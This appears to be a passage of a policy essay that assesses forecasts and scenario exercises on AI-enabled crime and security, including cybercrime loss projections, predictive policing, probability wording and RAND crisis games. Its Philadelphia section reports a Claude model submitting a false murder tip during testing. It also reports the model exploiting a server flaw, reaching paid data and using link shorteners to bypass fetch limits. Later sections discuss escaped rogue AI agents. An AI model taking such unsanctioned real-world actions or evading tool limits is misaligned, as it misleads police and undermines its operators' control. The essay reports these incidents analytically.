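The evidence for driverless vehicles as weapons is much weaker. Workshop participants thought one terrorist might send out many cars at once, but in the best-known vehicle attacks since then, such as the one in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, a person was driving. The workshop's 15-year forecast period runs until 2034, so it is too early to call the prediction a mistake.

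AI-driven cyber attacks look more like a rare development than video fakes do. Crude video fakes already existed in 2019, so participants only had to imagine better ones. To rank cyber attacks correctly, they would have had to foresee an ability that no AI system had yet shown. Participants put cyber attacks in the middle group, partly because they were unsure that criminals could carry them out. By September 2026, OpenAI's Astra model could carry out such attacks without step-by-step guidance.

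Their reason for putting forgery last is also out of date, since they thought AI could do little more than broadly imitate a painter's style. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a man with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by using automated accounts to play huge numbers of AI-generated songs. That isn't quite forgery, and $10 million is small compared with other online fraud, so a low rank for harm may still be right.

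The most serious error is that the 20 crimes don't include the production of sexual images of children, which AI has made much easier. In February 2025, Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation against a group that shared such images, all made with AI. Participants also tended to rate crimes against single victims low. They put AI-assisted stalking in the bottom group because they saw no way to do it on a large scale. But software that makes fake nude pictures of real people can harm a great many victims, one at a time.

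### Forecasts of cybercrime losses

A police chief can't work out from a ranking how many fraud investigators to hire. For that, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's ninth survey is more useful, because it asked for amounts of money. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from online crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median expert forecasts of future losses, in billions of dollars:

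| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25 | 31 |
| 2028 | 35 | 50 |
| 2031 | 46 | 70 |

With rapid AI progress, the 2031 figure is 52% higher, and the experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more. Many respondents expected AI-assisted deception to drive the increase, through fake video and audio, automated selection of victims and personalised messages. Those who gave high figures thought AI would help attackers more than defenders, who have to protect old computer systems and rely on staff who can be fooled.

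In these forecasts, the median expert expects cybercrime losses to grow more slowly than they have recently, even if AI surpasses people at most tasks. Losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. From $21 billion in 2025, the slow forecast implies growth of about 14% a year and the rapid one about 22%. The median expert may be right, since growth of 27% a year rarely lasts and banks can improve their checks. But experts have repeatedly underestimated AI, so a planner should probably take the $93 billion case seriously.

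The experts also expected losses in 2026 to be $6 billion higher with rapid progress. They answered in May and June 2026, and the two cases describe AI in 2030. Later progress can't cause fraud in 2026, so they were probably assuming that criminals are already more capable in a world on course for rapid progress. The same assumption may explain some of the $24 billion gap in 2031, in which case slowing AI down would prevent less than $24 billion in losses.

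Some decisions are the same under either forecast. Suppose a rule requiring banks to check large payments by phone would cost $1 billion a year and prevent 5% of losses. In 2031, it would save $2.3 billion with slow AI progress and $3.5 billion with rapid progress, so it would be worthwhile in either case. The forecasts are also easy to compare with the total the FBI publishes each year, though that total covers all online crime, with or without AI, and leaves out losses that victims don't report. If more victims reported their losses, the total would rise even if crime didn't.

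### Predictive policing in 2025

SHERPA, an EU-funded research project, used a scenario with no probabilities attached to study how the police might use AI. Work on the scenario began in late 2018 with a brainstorming session for 23 people. It looked ahead to 2025 because new policy often takes six or seven years. The project's partners wrote a draft, revised it after comments from the participants and then from a board of 27 experts, and asked more than 1,000 other people for their views. They sent the result to the European Commission in June 2019.

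In one scenario, budget cuts push many European police forces to adopt software that predicts where crimes will happen and who will commit them. Officers start to trust the software more than their own judgement, and those who disagree with it complain that they are treated like robots. The software raises fewer false alarms each year. American cities spend more on prediction after the 2020 election. European law requires police algorithms to be explainable, and criminals use the explanations to avoid detection. Independent watchdogs help win public support.

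Amnesty International reported in 2025 that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used crime-prediction software in some form. Los Angeles, however, dropped its best-known prediction program in April 2020. The Markup, a news site, checked more than 23,000 predictions made in 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1 in 200 matched a reported crime.

European law went further than the scenario. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits. The ban took effect less than six years after SHERPA's submission, so the partners had a good idea of how long policymaking takes.

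The scenario did not include AI that writes, such as the software some American police officers were using by 2024 to draft their reports from body-camera recordings.

The method made surprises such as machines that write police reports less likely to appear. The partners wanted consensus on one plausible future because they thought policymakers preferred a single clear course of action. A participant who suggested such machines would have had to persuade many others. If the partners had produced several contrasting futures, as the British government did with its set of five, one of them could have included the idea without everyone's agreement.

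The partners did not claim to be predicting 2025. Scoring their scenario as a forecast would be partly unfair, because they described some of its dangers so that politicians would prevent them. Nobody has shown that SHERPA influenced the AI Act, but several of the project's recommendations, such as training officers in how often prediction software is wrong, would have been sensible whether or not the software spread.

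### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was being tested on making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site run by the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a murder listed there. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

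None of the forecasts described so far included an AI system that accidentally gives false evidence to the police. The London workshop considered only crimes, which excludes the Philadelphia incident because it involved no criminal. In SHERPA's scenario, AI makes it easier for the public to report crimes online, but the reports come from people. The expert panel's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage was far too high to include such an incident. The nearest match is Slow Burn, the British government's least dramatic future, in which AI agents often delete files by mistake.

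Planners could have prepared for the general problem of an AI system acting on the real world during a test, even if they had not thought of murder tips. A longer list of possible events would not have helped much, because the number of websites and mistakes is practically unlimited. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts incidents into four groups, one of which includes wrongly submitted forms. In the other three, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

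Several ordinary precautions would have caught the tip, and none of them depends on what the form was for:

- Anthropic could have run the test on saved copies of web pages, so that nothing the model submitted reached anyone.
- It could have required a person's approval before the model submitted any form.
- Staff or another AI system could have reviewed the model's actions each day and found the tip in July.
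- The police could have asked anyone sending a tip to confirm it by phone or email.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which is close to the first option.

This is good evidence for building response capabilities that serve many futures, though it comes from a very mild case. Anthropic described the real-world impact of all these incidents as minimal and considered them much less severe than the security breaches it had reported in July and September. More false tips would do more harm. Suppose detectives receive 10 tips a day and 2 are useful. If AI agents added 1,000 false ones, the useful share would fall from 20% to about 0.2%, and detectives might stop reading tips. The same check on who sent a tip would work whether there was one false tip or a thousand.

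### What analysts mean by "unlikely"

Intelligence analysts usually express probabilities in words. To keep readers from interpreting the words differently, British analysts use a standard scale, the probability yardstick:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
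| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The gaps are deliberate, since the figures are approximate and analysts rarely have grounds to argue over 21% or 24%.

In May 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre, the agency that leads Britain's cyber defence, published an assessment of how AI would change cyber attacks up to 2027. The agency judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of an attack more effective and efficient, but that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. "Unlikely" means a chance of roughly one in three on the assessment's probability scale. A hospital manager who read the word in its everyday sense might have ignored the danger for two years.

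Two incidents soon came close to the outcome that the agency had called unlikely. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude for 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, with people making only a few key decisions. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 had no human attacker. Neither case clearly meets the description, because people directed the first and the second was an accident. Even a clear case would not have shown that the agency was wrong, since about three in ten of the events that analysts call "unlikely" can be expected to happen.

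The yardstick works much less well for rare events. "Remote chance" covers everything from just above zero to 5%, a range that includes three of the five likelihood bands in Britain's 2026 risk register. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. An analyst would have to describe both as a "remote chance", which would hide one of the widest disagreements about AI.

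Officials also couldn't use the term "remote chance" in a budget. The programme for shutting down escaped AI models breaks even at a yearly chance of 0.04%, and an official who hears only "remote chance" can't tell whether the figure is 4%, a hundred times the threshold, or 0.001%, a fortieth of it. The American scale has a similar problem, because its lowest term, "almost no chance", officially covers 1–5% and leaves no term for anything rarer.

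One remedy would be to split the lowest band by factors of ten, such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Analysts may not be able to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 for an event with no precedent, in which case they could give a range, such as "between 0.01% and 1%". The official would then at least know that a better estimate was worth seeking.

### The Canadian security workshop

Some security planners have left out the estimates altogether. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry discussed how AI might affect national security by 2030.

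The organisers prepared the scenarios in advance. As Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain, they combined five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition (many leading developers, two or three, or one). That makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 futures, from which they chose five:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Much as in 2025, but easier to control | Misuse by criminals and terrorists |
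| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | People gradually lose their say in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, AI-driven war |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction |

The organisers favoured extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They left out the case in which AI reaches about human level and stays there, since they expected developers to run many copies of such a system at once and soon move beyond that level. They included controllable superintelligence because some companies and politicians are aiming for it, though they thought people were very unlikely to be able to control a superintelligence.

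The main conclusion was that governments should start preparing now for the whole range of possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Participants also suggested arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers, checks to stop any company, leader or country from seizing control of the technology, and limits on AI in areas such as nuclear launch decisions. The most far-reaching recommendation was that nobody should develop AGI or superintelligence until the risk had been judged tolerable through a legitimate process.

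The workshop was useful for identifying decisions that a country might have to make in very different futures, but it is much weaker support for preferring one policy to another. Three of the five scenarios assume superintelligence by 2030. The organisers chose this assumption for its consequences, not its likelihood, and it guaranteed a long discussion of superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the work as a starting point and note that participants did not necessarily agree with everything in it.

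They also use a probability to argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan. A British analyst would call 5% a remote chance. The argument is reasonable for making a plan, which takes few resources, but a worldwide ban on development would need a much stronger one.

The workshop's least dramatic scenario, in which AI stalls at its early 2025 level, is already out of date. AI in 2026 is far more advanced, so that stall could now happen only if a disaster destroyed existing systems. A planner could still use the scenario by moving the stall to 2027, but the workshop's slowest future proved too cautious within two years.

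### RAND's crisis games

In *Infinite Potential*, a series of tabletop games from RAND, players assume that an AI crisis has begun and decide what to do. The method resembles high-impact/low-probability analysis, except that the players have to argue with one another. A game lasts two hours and has about 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, and they discuss their options. Then the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. In some games, they take the roles of senior officials who advise the US president. Note-takers record which questions the players could not answer, which response capabilities they lacked and which plans they wished someone had written.

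On 16 November 2026, RAND published the results of 26 games about AGI's effects on the economy and society. Players from government, business and civil society took part between April 2025 and May 2026. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) concludes that these effects could outpace every tool the government now has. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of work and overwhelm unemployment benefits and other support.

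The scenario had already told the players that AGI was causing a severe economic crisis, which makes their agreement across so many games less impressive. They might reasonably conclude that existing support was too small for a crisis of that size, but they could not show that such a crisis was likely. Many of the economists surveyed in 2025 and 2026 would probably dispute the starting point, since they mostly expected even rapid AI progress to change growth only modestly.

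Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe a smaller set of four games that comes closer to the case of the escaped model. The games began with a huge cyber attack on American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

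The players' plans depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter China from acting elsewhere, such as near Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down computer networks within days. A government could hardly do both. The players were in effect arguing about probabilities, with no figures and little evidence, when a mistake would do the most harm.

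The players wanted a team that could quickly analyse an AI system and trace an attack to its source. They suspected the government would need the AI companies' help, because most of the experts work for them. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, including stronger defences for critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and plans for disabling dangerous robots and vehicles. They did not know whether the United States could shut down such systems on a large scale, or how it would choose which ones to turn off.

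These findings are useful because officials can look for the missing plan or team without believing that the attack will happen. But 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, and in one game only one of the 12 players had worked in government. RAND plans more games before it draws conclusions about the best policies. The designers also chose a scenario in which the AI had already spread around the world, and many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. A game set a few days earlier might have produced a different list.

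A third *Infinite Potential* report from RAND (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten games, with 119 participants, about a biological attack using a virus designed with AI. Proposals included better disease surveillance, closer monitoring of how dangerous technology spreads, and more intelligence work. Players in both the cyber and the virus games wanted to find out sooner what was happening and who was behind it. That overlap supports the case for general response capabilities, but it doesn't extend to the economic games, where the main gap was in support for people who had lost their jobs.

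### When preparation becomes surveillance

Detecting rare threats earlier often means watching more people. Civil-liberties groups object that governments can use a rare threat to justify decades of surveillance. People can judge an ordinary policing measure by its results and argue for ending it if, for example, burglaries don't fall. But when attacks are very rare, a decade without one doesn't show whether the surveillance worked or there was nothing to find. Officials also risk more blame for ending the surveillance before an attack than for keeping it.

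The American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is strong evidence for this objection. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks, and the government later used one section of it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. That section was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until it lapsed in 2020. In 2014, the government's own privacy board said it could not find any case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation.

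Rarity also means that most suspects will be innocent. Suppose 10 people in a city of a million are planning an attack, and software correctly flags 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The software would flag 8 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, or about 1,250 innocent people for each plotter. Better software would help, but even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would leave about 125 innocent people for each plotter.

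This objection is especially difficult for people who base decisions on the worst possible outcome. If preventing extinction comes before everything else, no loss of privacy is too great. But permanent tyranny is also a terrible outcome, and the Canadian organisers listed it beside rogue AI. Members of the expert panel who expected more large democracies to become authoritarian under rapid AI progress argued that AI would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. A government that built such tools to stop a rogue AI could make tyranny more likely.

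Supporters of preparation can answer that a government with no plan is likely to do worse. Frightened politicians wrote the Patriot Act in weeks, and a law drafted calmly beforehand could have narrower powers and stronger safeguards. Supporters can also point out that much of the preparation for AI involves monitoring equipment. To find an escaped model, investigators need to know who is renting thousands of AI chips, and very few private citizens do that. Checks on synthetic DNA orders affect laboratories, and installing backup power in hospitals doesn't intrude on anyone's privacy.

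This reply is convincing for the programme to find escaped models, as long as the programme's powers stay limited to large computing centres. It would be less convincing if dangerous models could run on home computers, because investigators would then have a reason to search ordinary people's machines. The reply doesn't work for software that predicts which individuals will commit rare crimes, because the false suspects result from the crimes being rare.

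An expiry date is the usual safeguard, but the phone programme shows that legislators can renew a power almost automatically. A stricter rule would end the power unless an independent body with access to the secret files found that it had produced results. For a threat that has never occurred, the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as drills in which investigators try to find a model that testers have hidden on rented computers. If the investigators kept failing, the government would learn before a real escape that the power reduced privacy without providing protection.
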